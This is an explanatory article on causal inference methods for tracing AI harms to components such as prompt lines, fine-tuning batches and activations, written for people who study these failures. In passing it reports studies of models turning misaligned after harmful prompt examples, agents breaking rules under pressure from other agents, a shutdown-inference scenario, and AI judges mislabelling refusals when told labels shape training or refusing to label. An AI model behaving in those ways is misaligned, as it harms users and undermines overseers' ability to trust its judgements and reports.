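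The internal part's activity normally depends on the batch and the line, so swapping the line changes that activity too. To set the line to 0 while keeping the internal part at 1, an investigator has to hold that part at the value it had under the original prompt. Investigators therefore need to note, for each operation, what may respond to it and what stays fixed. Otherwise, one person may use "the effect of the line" to mean its total effect, while another uses it to mean only the effect that bypasses the internal part.

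*Encoding and inference on separable effects for sustained treatments* (2025) deals with drugs that patients take over a long period, and requires the components to match the original drug at every point in time. Timing also matters for a language model because it produces an answer one token at a time. An operation on its activations may apply only while the model reads the prompt, or at every token of the answer. If it applies at every token, the two runs are hard to match, because the baseline run will soon produce different words and its twelfth token may be unrelated to the twelfth token of the harmful answer. One solution is to feed the same answer to both runs and compare the probability each run assigns to it.

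### Three tests of a split

Someone must be able to change each component without changing the others. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) describes a treatment that is hard to split in this way. A trial invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and gave 552 others a booklet. The researchers expected the workshops to reduce depression by building confidence and helping people find work. Splitting this treatment would require one workshop that directly affected only re-employment and another that directly affected only mental health, and it is hard to imagine what either would contain.

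Changing one component separately doesn't require taking the original treatment apart. Statins lower cholesterol but give some patients muscle pain. Stensrud and Dukes (2021), in *Translating questions to estimands in randomized clinical trials with intercurrent events*, point to PCSK9 inhibitors, newer drugs that lower cholesterol without acting on the pathways that can lead to muscle pain. These drugs can stand in for a statin with its muscle effects set to 0. An engineer does something similar by replacing a suspect sentence with a neutral one.

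Stensrud and colleagues add that substitutes can explain the original treatment only if both work through the same intermediate variables. If a new drug prevented heart attacks through a different mechanism, researchers couldn't learn from it how statins work. Stensrud and Dukes also warn that estimating a separable effect does not guarantee that the components exist.

The components must also reproduce the original system when they are all set to 1 and the baseline when they are all set to 0. *Conditional separable effects* (2020) calls this the modified treatment assumption, which the six-arm trial described earlier would check. This is easy to check for prompts, because the model receives the same input if the joined pieces match the original text character for character.

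Training data can fail this test. Suppose the developer shuffled the bad medical answers among thousands of ordinary ones. An investigator who trains on the ordinary answers first and the bad ones afterwards uses the same examples in a different order, so the final weights will differ. Before removing anything, the investigator should use several random seeds to check that the reassembled model misbehaves about as often as the original.

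Finally, each component must act only along its assigned paths, a condition called isolation. Steen and Vansteelandt use the placebo-controlled trial as an example. A drug can help patients through its chemistry and their expectations, and a placebo removes the chemistry while keeping the expectations. But side effects may tell patients that they have the real drug, and then its chemistry affects their expectations too. To avoid this, researchers sometimes use an active placebo, which imitates the side effects.

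Deleting a line from a prompt also shortens the prompt and moves every later token to an earlier position. Replacing the line with a neutral one that has the same number of tokens avoids both effects.

A split that fails one of these tests may still be useful, depending on which test it fails. Without an operation, there is no experiment to run or predict. If the components don't reassemble, the investigator learns about a different system from the one that caused the harm. If isolation fails, the investigator can still run the mixed arms, but a component's effect may be neither purely direct nor purely indirect, as with the blood-pressure treatment.

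### A split that works and one that doesn't

Lai, Yu and Huang give a medical example that comes close to the ideal in *Reframing cross-world independence for identifying path-specific effects* (2025). Their example is a cancer drug, an antibody with three binding parts. In their causal graph, one part activates immune cells, another acts on a growth-signalling pathway, and the third directly affects the killing of cancer cells. They note that assigning parts to paths this way takes a lot of prior knowledge.

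An AI system can be split just as cleanly. Suppose a company releases an update with a new system prompt and a new filter, a separate program that reads each draft answer and blocks dangerous ones. These two changes make up the whole update, and the company can undo either one without the other. The prompt affects what users see only through the draft, and the filter acts only on the draft. The graph is the same as for cigarettes, with the draft in place of hypertension.

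In the invented figures below, the company has data only for the first and last rows.

| System prompt | Filter | Dangerous drafts | Share of them the filter lets through | Dangerous answers delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | New | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| New | Old | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Old | New | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Old | Old | 2% | 20% | 0.4% |

The two middle rows assume that each filter catches the same share of dangerous drafts whichever prompt produced them. That could be wrong, for example if the new prompt leads to subtler errors. The company can check by running the old filter on stored drafts from the new release. The split would fail if blocked drafts went back to the model for another attempt, because the filter would then affect the drafts too.

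Suppose an investigator wants to split the bad medical training data into wrong advice and a confident tone. To set the tone to 0, someone rewrites every answer to sound unsure. But an answer like "I'm not certain, so you may want to see a doctor" is better advice as well as less confident, so the rewriting changes both components and isolation fails. The rewriting may also introduce stylistic habits that belong to neither component. If so, answers rewritten to be wrong and confident won't have the same effect as the original data, and the split fails to reassemble. The investigator could still compare the rewritten data with the original, but should describe the result as the effect of that rewriting rather than of tone.

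### Why the mixed arms have to be run

In the filter example, the company can estimate two arms from the other two because both prompts produce some dangerous drafts and some harmless ones. Robins and colleagues state that Proposition 2, the general condition for inferring mixed arms, assumes positivity, but positivity fails for activations in a deterministic network.

Take one user message, with either the suspect line (1) or the neutral line (0) in the system prompt. Let M be the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model draws any token. Up to that point nothing is random. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) treats a transformer as a causal model in which the internal variables follow deterministically from outside conditions such as the input. For this message, then, M has exactly one value under each prompt. To infer Y(1, M(0)), an analyst would need

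E[Y | treatment = 1, M = M(0), this message].

This is the average outcome among runs that had the suspect line but whose activations equaled their baseline values. Such runs exist only if M(1) = M(0), in which case the line has no effect on M and there is no indirect effect to measure. The formula therefore cannot be evaluated when the line does change M.

Pooling many conversations doesn't solve the problem, because it would require some other message, combined with the suspect line, to produce the activations that this message produces with the neutral line. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts lead to different full final states at the last token, except for a set of weights with probability zero, and that gradient-based training doesn't create exceptions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends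 the result to the probabilities that a model gives to its outputs, and notes that the proof assumes real numbers, while actual models store numbers with finite precision.

A coarser mediator M, such as one that records only whether one neuron is active, can take the same value under both prompts. But the user's message is a confounder because it affects both that neuron and the answer, and adjusting for the exact message brings back the original problem. The analyst could avoid this by assuming that messages with the same neuron reading are alike in every other way that matters, but that assumption would be hard to justify.

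So we can't learn from logged conversations with and without the suspect line, however many we have, what the model would do with the line present and M at its baseline value, M(0). Testing this requires running the model with the line present and writing M(0) into the network, which may create a state that no real input would produce.

### Training data meet in the weights

For training data, the obstacle is a common child. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on two batches, A and B. At each step, the training program updates the weights:

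new weights = old weights − step size × gradient on the current examples.

The program computes the gradient at the old weights, which already reflect earlier examples. Both batches therefore directly affect the same weights, so by Proposition 2, the results of training on both and on neither are not enough to infer what either batch would do alone. Leaving the weights out of the graph wouldn't help, because both batches would then directly affect the output.

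Suppose the original model never gives dangerous advice and the model trained on both batches gives it 20% of the time. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | A alone | B alone |
|---|---|---|
| Only A is harmful | 20% | 0% |
| Only B is harmful | 0% | 20% |
| Either batch is enough | 20% | 20% |
| The harm needs both | 0% | 0% |

Testing the two existing models further would make the 0% and 20% figures more precise, but it wouldn't favour any row over the others.

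Sometimes one mixed arm already exists. If the model was trained on A and then B, a copy of the weights saved in between shows what A does alone, provided the training settings for A didn't depend on B. The developer would still have to train a model on B alone.

The investigator can also train a separate adapter, a small set of added weights, on each batch and switch the adapters on and off. The mixed arms then take little compute to run. But neither adapter adjusts to the other during training, so the two together may not reproduce the model that trained on both batches, and the investigator would have to check whether they do. Influence functions avoid retraining by using gradients to estimate the effect of leaving examples out, but they rely on further assumptions.

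### Running the same model twice

Activation patching can produce Y(1, M(0)) because answering a question doesn't change a model's weights, so the second run can start from exactly the same state as the first.

*Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) sets out the equations behind such quantities. In the notation used here:

- M(0) = f(0, e)
- Y(1, M(0)) = g(1, M(0), e′)

Here e and e′ stand for everything else that influences the mediator and the outcome. Medical researchers don't know the functions f and g, or the values of e and e′ for a particular patient, so they assume cross-world independence.

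With a language model, f is the part of the network that computes M, and g is the rest of the network plus the random sampling of tokens. An investigator can evaluate f on the baseline prompt and g on the treatment prompt. The investigator doesn't need to assume cross-world independence, because both runs use the same user message. Across different conversations the assumption would generally be false, since the user's message is part of both e and e′.

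The same approach works for a variable on two paths, such as inflammation in the smoking example. In a network, an investigator can compute the variable once under each prompt, then send the treated value along one path and the baseline value along the other.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) gives a general procedure, called Treeify, for splitting a network into paths that can be changed separately. It copies every part of the network whose output goes to more than one place, until each path has its own copy of the input. When all the copies receive the same prompt, the output is the same as the original network's. Changing one copy of the input affects only the path that starts there.

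The difficulty is the number of paths. Lai and colleagues count 2^p paths for p mediators in sequence, if each can affect all the later ones. If each layer's attention stage and block of neurons are counted separately, GPT-3 has 192 mediators in sequence and about 6 × 10^57 paths, even without separating the attention heads or token positions.

Researchers test a few paths at a time. To measure how one attention head affects a later part of the network, *Interpretability in the Wild* first records activations on two prompts. It then reruns the original prompt, replacing that head's output with its output from the other prompt and holding the other heads at their original values. It saves the values that reach the later part and inserts them into a final run on the original prompt.

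### Mediators that the analysis leaves out

Lai and colleagues argue that cross-world independence fails in medicine because analysts leave mediators out of their models. Suppose the treatment changes a variable V, which affects both the mediator M and the outcome Y. V(0), its value without treatment, influences M(0), and V(1), its value with treatment, influences Y(1, m). If a hidden trait affects both V(0) and V(1), then M(0) and Y(1, m) will be related, which violates cross-world independence. Lai and colleagues recommend that analysts include enough mediators, as they already do with confounders. Where a mediator may still be missing, they suggest modelling a hypothetical one to see how much it could change the result.

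V is only partly comparable to a confounder. A confounder such as age at the start of a trial is the same under either treatment, so one measurement is enough, but V has two possible values for each patient, one under each treatment, and researchers see only one of them. Lai and colleagues' formulas show that analysts who measure V must still either study narrower effects along particular paths or assume that V(1) and V(0) are independent, which is hard to believe of something like inflammation.

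For a neural network, investigators have a complete list of mediators. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) treats the network's computation graph as the full causal graph, with every component a possible mediator between input and output. Software can record them all. One run gives V(1) but not V(0), so an investigator can record the same message under both prompts to get both values.

Leaving out a mediator can still mislead people about what a result means. Suppose two attention heads carry the same information, and an investigator studies only one of them. The patched run gives the correct Y(1, M(0)) for that head, but the direct effect includes whatever passes through the other head, so a reader could wrongly conclude that attention heads hardly matter.

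The computation graph also leaves out mediators outside the network, such as an assistant's web searches or its notes from earlier conversations. Suppose the suspect line makes the assistant look up home remedies, and the search results change between runs. Unless someone has stored the results, the investigator can't separate the effect of the line from the effect of the new pages.

### What each component requires

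| Component | Operation that sets it to 0 | What someone must run | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line in the system prompt | Swap in a neutral line of the same length | Repeated answers with each version | Whoever controls the system prompt, or anyone with the weights and the full prompt |
| Feature of the user's message | Rewrite the message without it | Repeated answers to both versions | Any user, if the rest of the system stays the same |
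| Batch of fine-tuning data | Replace it with harmless examples | New fine-tuning runs, with several seeds | Whoever has the starting weights, the data and the training settings |
| Part of the original training data | Leave it out or replace it | A new training run from the beginning | In practice, usually only the developer |
| Activations of an internal part | Overwrite them with baseline values | One baseline run to record them, then a patched run | Anyone with the weights |
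| One path inside the network | Send the baseline value along that path only | Recorded runs on both prompts, then patched runs | Anyone with the weights |
| Output filter | Restore the earlier version | The earlier filter on stored drafts | The company that operates the filter |

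## Running the combinations and reading the result

A factorial experiment runs every combination of the components. In the chest-pain case, the bad batch and the suspect line can each be present or absent, which gives four arms, and a developer who can retrain the model and edit the prompt can run all of them. *Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (Pashley and Bind, 2019) sets out the method for any number of two-level treatments, such as exposure to several pesticides. In medicine, each person usually belongs to only one arm, but a developer can put the same question to a language model in all four, so the arms don't differ in how hard their questions are.

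In the two invented cases below, the figures are the percentage of answers that would delay emergency care.

| Arm | Batch | Line | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| Batch only | 1 | 0 | 3% | 38% |
| Line only | 0 | 1 | 2% | 39% |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 40% | 40% |

A developer who compared only the old system with the new one would see the rate rise from 1% to 40% in both cases. But in Case A, removing the batch lowers the rate to 2%, and removing the line lowers it to 3%. In Case B, the rate is still 39% without the batch and 38% without the line.

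With all four arms, the developer can calculate the interaction:

interaction = both − batch only − line only + neither

This is 40 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 36 points in Case A and 40 − 38 − 39 + 1 = −36 points in Case B. Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply the same four-term formula to attention heads, but Pashley and Bind halve the result, so they would report 18 points for Case A. Readers who compare papers need to check which version each one uses.

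Because of the interaction, the effects of removing each component don't add up to the total effect. In Case A, the two removals lower the rate by 38 and 37 points, which add up to 75, but the total effect is only 39. The 36 points of harm that need both components disappear with either removal, so the sum counts them twice. In Case B, the removals lower the rate by only 1 and 2 points. The sum leaves out 36 points of harm that remain when either component is removed alone.

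### Equal shares, opposite structures

The Shapley value is a popular way to summarize each component's effect in a single number. It comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. To calculate it, an investigator imagines adding the components one at a time in every possible order and averages the change each one makes across those orders.

In Case A, the batch adds 2 points if it comes first and 38 if it comes after the line, so its share is the average, 20. The line adds 1 point if it comes first and 37 if it comes after the batch, so its share is 19. In Case B, the batch adds 37 points if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, for a share of 19. The line adds 38 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, for a share of 20.

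The shares add up to 39 in each case, which is the main attraction of the method. But they are almost the same in both cases, even though fixing one component solves the problem in Case A and does almost nothing in Case B. With two components, each Shapley share is the component's effect on its own plus half the interaction. For the batch, that is 2 + 18 = 20 in Case A and 37 − 18 = 19 in Case B. You can't tell from the shares alone whether the interaction was positive or negative.

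For n components, *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) gives the general formula:

share of i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other components, |S| is the number of components in S, and v(S) is the harm rate when only the components in S are at 1.

*Shapley Sets* (2023) gives an example of how the shares can mislead. A model computes x₁ + 2x₂x₃, and each input has risen from its average of 0 to a value of 1. Each input gets a share of 1, but moving x₂ back to 0 lowers the output by 2, while moving x₁ back lowers it by only 1. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues more generally that, when inputs interact, Shapley values are a poor guide to which change would alter the output most.

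### Necessary, sufficient and share

An investigator can avoid this confusion by reporting three separate verdicts:

- Necessary: setting the component to 0, with the others at 1, removes at least 90% of the total effect.
- Sufficient: setting the component to 1, with the others at 0, produces at least 90% of the total effect.
- Share: the part of the total effect that a stated rule, such as Shapley's, assigns to the component.

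The investigator should choose the threshold, here 90%, before seeing the results. In Case A, both components are necessary, because removing the batch eliminates 97% of the effect and removing the line eliminates 95%. Neither is sufficient. In Case B, both are sufficient and neither is necessary, which philosophers call overdetermination.

Necessity matters most to someone who has to stop the harm today. In Case A the company can delete the line, which is much quicker than retraining, but in Case B it has to remove both components.

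Sufficiency matters when deciding whether to use a component elsewhere. The batch in Case B would make the model dangerous for a customer with a harmless prompt. In Case A the same customer would see a rate of only 3%. This doesn't make the batch safe, because another customer's prompt might have the same effect as the suspect line.

A share is useful for dividing a cost, for instance between the data supplier and the company that wrote the prompt. They would still have to agree on the rule for dividing it, and neither could use the result to choose a repair.

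Both patterns occur in real experiments. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with eight pieces of advice in the prompt. The advice was either harmful or safe, and the prompt either did or didn't tell the model to continue in the same manner. The model then answered questions on unrelated subjects. With harmful financial advice and the instruction to continue, 54.3% of the answers were misaligned. In the other three combinations, none were. This is an extreme form of Case A's pattern, with an interaction as large as the total effect.

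The pattern of Case B appears in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026), a study of AI agents that break a rule after reading messages from other agents. In some conversations, Chidichimo planted two messages, either of which was enough to cause the violation. Removing the single most necessary message lowered the violation rate only from 99% to 81%, while removing the group that Chidichimo's method selected lowered it to 7%.

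Such redundancy was also common in conversations that the agents wrote themselves. It accounted for 61% of the 485 violations analysed, while several messages were jointly necessary in only 5%. Someone who tests messages one at a time would often conclude that none of them mattered.

Chidichimo also tested Shapley values as a guide to repair. Across all the planted conversations, removing the messages with the highest estimated Shapley values left a violation rate of 21%. Searching for effective combinations with the same number of model evaluations left a rate of 6%.

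### How precise the rates are

If each arm has 1,000 independent outputs, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points on a rate of 40% and 0.6 points on a rate of 1%. For the interaction, the investigator adds up the sampling variances of the four arms:

standard error = √( Σ p(1 − p) / 1,000 )

Here p is the harm rate in each arm. The interaction is 36 ± 3.4 points in Case A and −36 ± 5.3 in Case B, so 1,000 outputs are enough to tell the cases apart but too few to measure the small effects in Case B. For example, removing the batch in Case B changes the harm rate by 1 ± 4.3 points, which is compatible with no effect.

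These margins are too narrow if the outputs are not independent. Suppose the 1,000 outputs are five answers to each of 200 questions, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The margin on the 40% rate then grows from 3 points to more than 5.

The choice of harmful examples can matter even more. Liu and colleagues compared two ways of presenting harmful financial advice using ten different sets of examples, and the difference ranged from 11 to 41 points across the sets. To allow for this, they averaged repeated answers to the same question and calculated margins of error by resampling both the questions and the sets of examples.

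Grading errors also affect the result. Liu and colleagues used an AI grader, which caught 85.1% of the answers that people judged misaligned and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the others. With such a grader, the measured rate would be about 1% for an arm with no dangerous answers and about 35% for an arm with a true rate of 40%. The 36-point interaction in Case A would shrink to about 30 points.

More outputs can't make up for too few training runs. Suppose that fine-tuning on the same data with different seeds produces models whose harm rates vary with a standard deviation of 5 points (another invented figure). The standard error for a rate near 40% would then be:

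| Training runs | Outputs per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.2 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5.0 points |
| 5 | 200 | 2.7 points |

Sampling ten times as many outputs from one model measures that model more precisely, but it doesn't show what another run on the same data would produce. Spreading the original 1,000 outputs over five runs cuts the error almost in half.

How many runs an investigator needs depends on the claim. One model is enough to find out what the line does to the model already in use. A claim about what the batch does needs several pairs of training runs, with one run in each pair including the batch and the other leaving it out. The investigator can then calculate the interaction for each pair and see how much it varies.

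### More than two suspects

An experiment with k components has 2^k arms, so each new component doubles the number of arms. Three components need 8 arms, ten need 1,024, and twenty need more than a million. *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (2012) notes that there are 2^k − 1 effects to estimate, most of which are interactions.

A fractional factorial design runs only some of the arms. Pashley and Bind describe one for three components that has four arms, one for each component alone and one for all three together. But the estimated effect of each component then includes the interaction between the other two. Statisticians call such effects aliased, and more data from the same arms won't separate them.

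Suppose the company in Case A also suspects a web search tool, which in fact makes no difference. The four arms would then give these results:

| Arm | Dangerous answers |
|---|---|
| Search tool only | 1% |
| Batch only | 3% |
| Line only | 2% |
| All three | 40% |

The two arms with the search tool average 20.5% and the two without it average 2.5%, so the tool appears to add 18 points. The same calculation gives 20 points for the batch and 19 for the line, so the harmless tool appears to have nearly as large an effect as the two real causes.

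Fractional designs rely on effect hierarchy, the assumption that interactions matter less than the effects of single components, and effect sparsity, the assumption that only a few effects matter. Case A violates effect hierarchy, and the assumption may also fail in other investigations of a combination of training and prompt.

The assumptions are easier to defend with more components. With six, running 32 of the 64 arms is enough for each component's effect to be aliased only with the interaction among all five others, and each two-way interaction only with the interaction among the other four.

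Another option is to let early results determine which arms to run next. Chidichimo's method starts with every message removed and puts a message back only if the pressure to break the rule stays low. The messages still removed at the end form a set whose removal blocks the violation. The method then searches from the other direction for a set that is enough to cause the violation. It uses these searches and tests of individual messages to shortlist at most eight messages, then tries every combination of them, which takes at most 256 arms.

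The method finds repairs more reliably than complete explanations. On the tasks used to develop it, it identified exactly the right messages in 68% of the cases where the violation required three messages together. On new tasks, it did so in none of the four such cases. Removing any one of the three messages is enough to stop the violation, so a repair can work even when the explanation is incomplete.

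A strong language model can also suggest where to look. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the transcripts and named exactly the planted messages in 2,516 of 2,520 harmful conversations. In conversations that agents wrote themselves, it had to remove an average of 5.4 messages to bring violations down to 9%, while Chidichimo's method had to remove 2.7. An investigator could get a shortlist from such a model and check it by running the combinations.

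### From an average rate to one answer

A user who received dangerous advice may ask whether that particular answer would have been safe without the bad batch. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, separate two probabilities that bear on individual cases:

- Probability of necessity: among cases where the cause was present and the harm occurred, how often the harm would not have occurred without the cause. Courts need this when they decide on liability.
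- Probability of sufficiency: among cases where the cause was absent and no harm occurred, how often the cause would have produced the harm. Policymakers need this when they consider exposing more people.

Experiments usually give only a range for either. Let p₁ be the harm rate with the component and p₀ the rate without it, and suppose nothing confounds the comparison. Then the probability of necessity lies between

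max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ and min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁.

With the line present in Case A, the rate of dangerous answers is 40% with the batch and 2% without it, so at least 95% of the dangerous answers depended on the batch. In Case B the rates are 40% and 39%, so the share that depended on the batch could be anywhere from 2.5% to 100%.

The range in Case B is so wide because different changes in individual answers can produce the same overall rates. Removing the batch might leave 39 of every 40 dangerous answers dangerous and make only one safe. Or it might make 19 of the 40 safe but make 18 currently safe answers dangerous. The rate without the batch would be 39% in both cases.

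Courts have often required an exposure to at least double the risk before they hold someone responsible. Tian and Pearl show that this rule is conservative. If the risk more than doubles, the probability of necessity must be above 50%, but it can also be above 50% when the risk hardly rises. In their invented example, a drug trial finds that 1.6% of treated patients die, compared with 1.4% of untreated patients. The trial alone gives a lower bound of 12.5% on the probability of necessity. Adding data on patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug raises the bound to 100%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains how knowing part of the causal graph can also narrow the range.

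With a language model, the investigator can change one component and regenerate the answer with the original sampling noise. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) define counterfactuals the same way in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, with the actual and alternative cases sharing all their random noise. If removing either the batch or the line alone leaves the answer dangerous, but removing both makes it safe, the dangerous answer was overdetermined.

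The result depends on how the original program drew its tokens, so reusing the random seed isn't always enough. Removing the batch also means switching to another trained model, and a second comparison model with a different training seed might give a different result. The investigator should replay the answer on several comparison models and report how many gave a safe answer.

Chidichimo instead reran each decision with fresh noise, up to 20 times per arm. This measures how risky the conversation was, rather than what would have happened to the exact answer the user received.

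### Preemption and actual causation

Even a perfect replay of all four arms can fail to show which component produced the harmful output. Suppose the suspect line is an instruction to send a stored home-remedy card if one matches the question, and to let the model write an answer only if none does. A user asks about chest pain and receives a card that recommends sleep. If only the line were removed, the badly trained model would have written equally dangerous advice, and if only the batch were removed, the assistant would still have sent the card.

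The batch contributed nothing to this answer because the model never wrote an answer, even though the four replays look just like overdetermination. Philosophers call this preemption, in which one cause acts and prevents another from acting.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation, the causing of one particular event, to handle such cases. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a simpler version with three conditions:

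1. The proposed cause and the outcome both happened.
2. For some set of other variables, possibly empty, if someone freezes them at the values they actually had, changing the cause prevents the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the proposed cause meets these conditions.

In the home-remedy case, the investigator can freeze the fact that the model wrote nothing. If the investigator then removes the line, no card goes out and no answer replaces it, so the line is a cause. Removing the batch doesn't prevent the harm, whichever facts the investigator freezes, so the batch is not a cause.

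When two components overdetermine an answer, the 2015 definition counts the pair as the cause and each component as only part of it. Earlier versions, which let the analyst give other variables values they never had, counted each component as a cause. When an answer needed both components, as most of the dangerous answers in Case A did, all versions count each component as a cause.

A related measure, the degree of responsibility, is 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the component. Each component scores 1 if both were needed to produce the answer, and 1/2 if either was enough. Unlike Shapley shares, these scores distinguish the two cases.

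A weakness of the definition is that what counts as a cause depends on which variables the causal model includes. Halpern's example is a forest fire in which lightning and a dropped match were each enough to start it. In the simplest model, they form a joint cause. If someone adds a variable for whether the match started the fire alone, lightning becomes the only cause, although the fire is the same. Halpern defends this because the choice of variables reflects what the investigator cares about, but admits to knowing no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues that the main definitions in this tradition violate a principle they ought to satisfy.

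The choice of variables matters for language models too. A stored card leaves a clear record of which route produced the answer. If the batch and the line both act through the same activations, there may be no separate event to hold fixed, so an investigator has little basis for saying that one preempted the other.

Searching for the right facts to freeze also takes a lot of computing time. In a test by Urbaniak and colleagues with a 60-minute limit, an exact search ran out of time at 17 variables. Their method, which averages over random samples of frozen facts and gives a graded score instead of a yes or no, handled at least 73. However, sampling can miss a rare combination that matters.

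### Wording a verdict

A report on Case A, with five training runs for each version of the data, might read:

> We fine-tuned five models on the original batch and five on a corrected version, and tested each with the suspect line and with a neutral one. Across 1,000 answers per combination, the rate of dangerous answers was 1% with neither component, 3% with the batch alone, 2% with the line alone and 40% with both. Almost all of the increase required both components, so we do not name a single driver. Removing the line stops most of the harm in this product, but models trained on the batch may still be dangerous with prompts we did not test.

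For Case B, the figures would change and the last three sentences would become:

Either component alone produced almost all of the increase, so removing only one would leave the rate near 40%. The company needs to remove both to lower it substantially.

A finding about one user's answer needs its own statement:

> We replayed this answer with its original sampling noise. It remained dangerous when we only removed the line, and when we only replaced the model with any of the five trained on corrected data. When we made both changes, it was safe with all five models. Either component was enough to produce this answer, and we found no record showing that one acted before the other.

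## Splitting the prompt

The suspect line in the chest-pain case is easy to change because it is a separate sentence. Other features are spread across a prompt. A user's message can sound urgent because of its wording, punctuation and length, and an AI agent may have to infer from several emails that a company plans to shut it down. To set such a feature to 0, an investigator can delete or replace the text that conveys it, or rewrite the passage so that only the feature changes.

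### Deleting, replacing and rewriting

Deletion is the simplest operation, but the remaining text may still hint at what is missing. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges, which are models that grade the behaviour of other models. Each judge read transcripts in which Claude, a model made by Anthropic, refused an order on ethical grounds, such as an order to help maintain a surveillance system. The judge then labelled whether Claude had followed its operator's instructions, so the right answer was always "non-compliant".

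The researchers varied one sentence, which explained how the developer would use the label. These are the results for Claude Mythos Preview as the judge, with 90 calls per version:

| Sentence in the judge's prompt | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Training will discourage behaviour labelled non-compliant | 85.6% |
| None (sentence deleted) | 27.8% |
| Training will discourage behaviour labelled compliant | 16.7% |

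The original sentence has an effect of 58 points compared with deletion and 69 points compared with the reversed version. After the deletion, the prompt still described the judge as a classifier in a training pipeline, which could suggest that its label would affect training. The reversed sentence isn't neutral either, because it gives the judge a reason to label correctly. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they measure different effects, so a report has to specify which one it used.

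Changing a prompt can also change how often a model answers. When Lynch and colleagues kept the original sentence and added a stricter definition of compliance, Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%. But 75.6% of its responses contained no valid label, mostly because it refused to give one. Only about 18% of all responses gave the right label.

Investigators can change a feature that has no sentence of its own, such as tone, only by rewriting the prompt. They often ask a language model to do this, with an instruction such as "make this message calm and change nothing else". In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied such rewrites as a way to test reward models, which score answers during training. They found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever feature they had asked it to change. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore also measures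 the effect of correcting the typos.

Rewriting the text twice separates the effect of tone from the effect of the rewriting itself. As an invented example, suppose urgent messages about chest pain get dangerous answers 30% of the time, and calm rewrites of them 18%. The investigator then has a model rewrite the calm versions to sound urgent again, and these get dangerous answers 24% of the time. The rewriting model has tidied both sets of rewrites, so the effect of urgency is 24 − 18 = 6 points. The other 6 points of the original 12-point difference come from the tidying.

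This works under two assumptions. The first is that the unintended changes are the same in both directions. If the rewriting model lengthens messages when it makes them calmer and shortens them when it makes them urgent, a second rewrite won't separate the effect of urgency from that of length. The second is that the unintended changes don't alter the feature's effect. If urgency matters more in messages full of typos, the 6-point estimate is correct for tidy messages but too low for the ones users sent.

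### Features that cannot be set separately

Some features can't be changed alone. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, give the example of a passage's ideological orientation, which nobody can change without also changing the passage's rhetoric, framing and arguments. They conclude that these belong to the treatment, and that an investigator should not try to hold them fixed.

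The condition they require is separability, which means that someone can change the feature without changing anything else in the same segment of text that affects the outcome. They prove that separability implies independent support, meaning that every possible value of the feature can occur together with every possible value of the rest:

possible pairs (feature, rest) = all values of the feature × all values of the rest.

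In a medical prompt, for example, an urgent tone and a mention of chest pain have independent support because someone can write a prompt with both, either one, or neither. Mentioning a child and asking for a child's dose don't have independent support, because a prompt can't ask for a child's dose without mentioning a child in some way. One of the four combinations is therefore impossible, and an investigator can measure the effect of the mention only in prompts that don't ask for a child's dose.

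A combination can also be possible but missing from the data. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, imagine a set of reviews in which all the positive ones are about food and all the negative ones are about drinks. An analyst who has only those reviews can't separate sentiment from subject, but an experimenter can write a missing combination, such as a negative review of a soup.

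Researchers can avoid many of these problems by assembling texts from interchangeable parts. Nakamura and Imai reanalyse a survey experiment about the 2019 Hong Kong protests, in which each respondent read two or three randomly chosen arguments. The researchers had written many versions of each argument, which gave more than 500,000 possible texts. The effect of one argument, that the United States had made a commitment to Hong Kong, depended on its position in the text. Moving a suspect line within a prompt may therefore change its effect.

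Another approach is to let other features vary and adjust for them statistically. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) generate texts by shifting a model's activations in a chosen direction while it writes, and warn that this tends to change related features too. An analyst can adjust for those changes by representing each text as an embedding, here a list of numbers for the whole text. But a detailed embedding also encodes whether the text has the feature under study, so no text with the feature has a comparable text without it, and positivity fails. A less detailed embedding misses some of the unwanted changes. Feldman and colleagues try to avoid both problems by removing information about the feature from the embedding before they adjust.

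### Content and style in 20,000 headlines

People often suspect that a model reacted to a request's phrasing rather than its content. Testing this requires a way to change the style without changing the content, and Wibisono and Wang tried to learn one from 20,000 news headlines.

For each headline, they had Llama 3.1 8B write two others, one with the same content in a different style and one in the same style but about universities. They then trained a system to split a headline's embedding into a content part and a style part, so that they could combine the content of one headline with the style of another.

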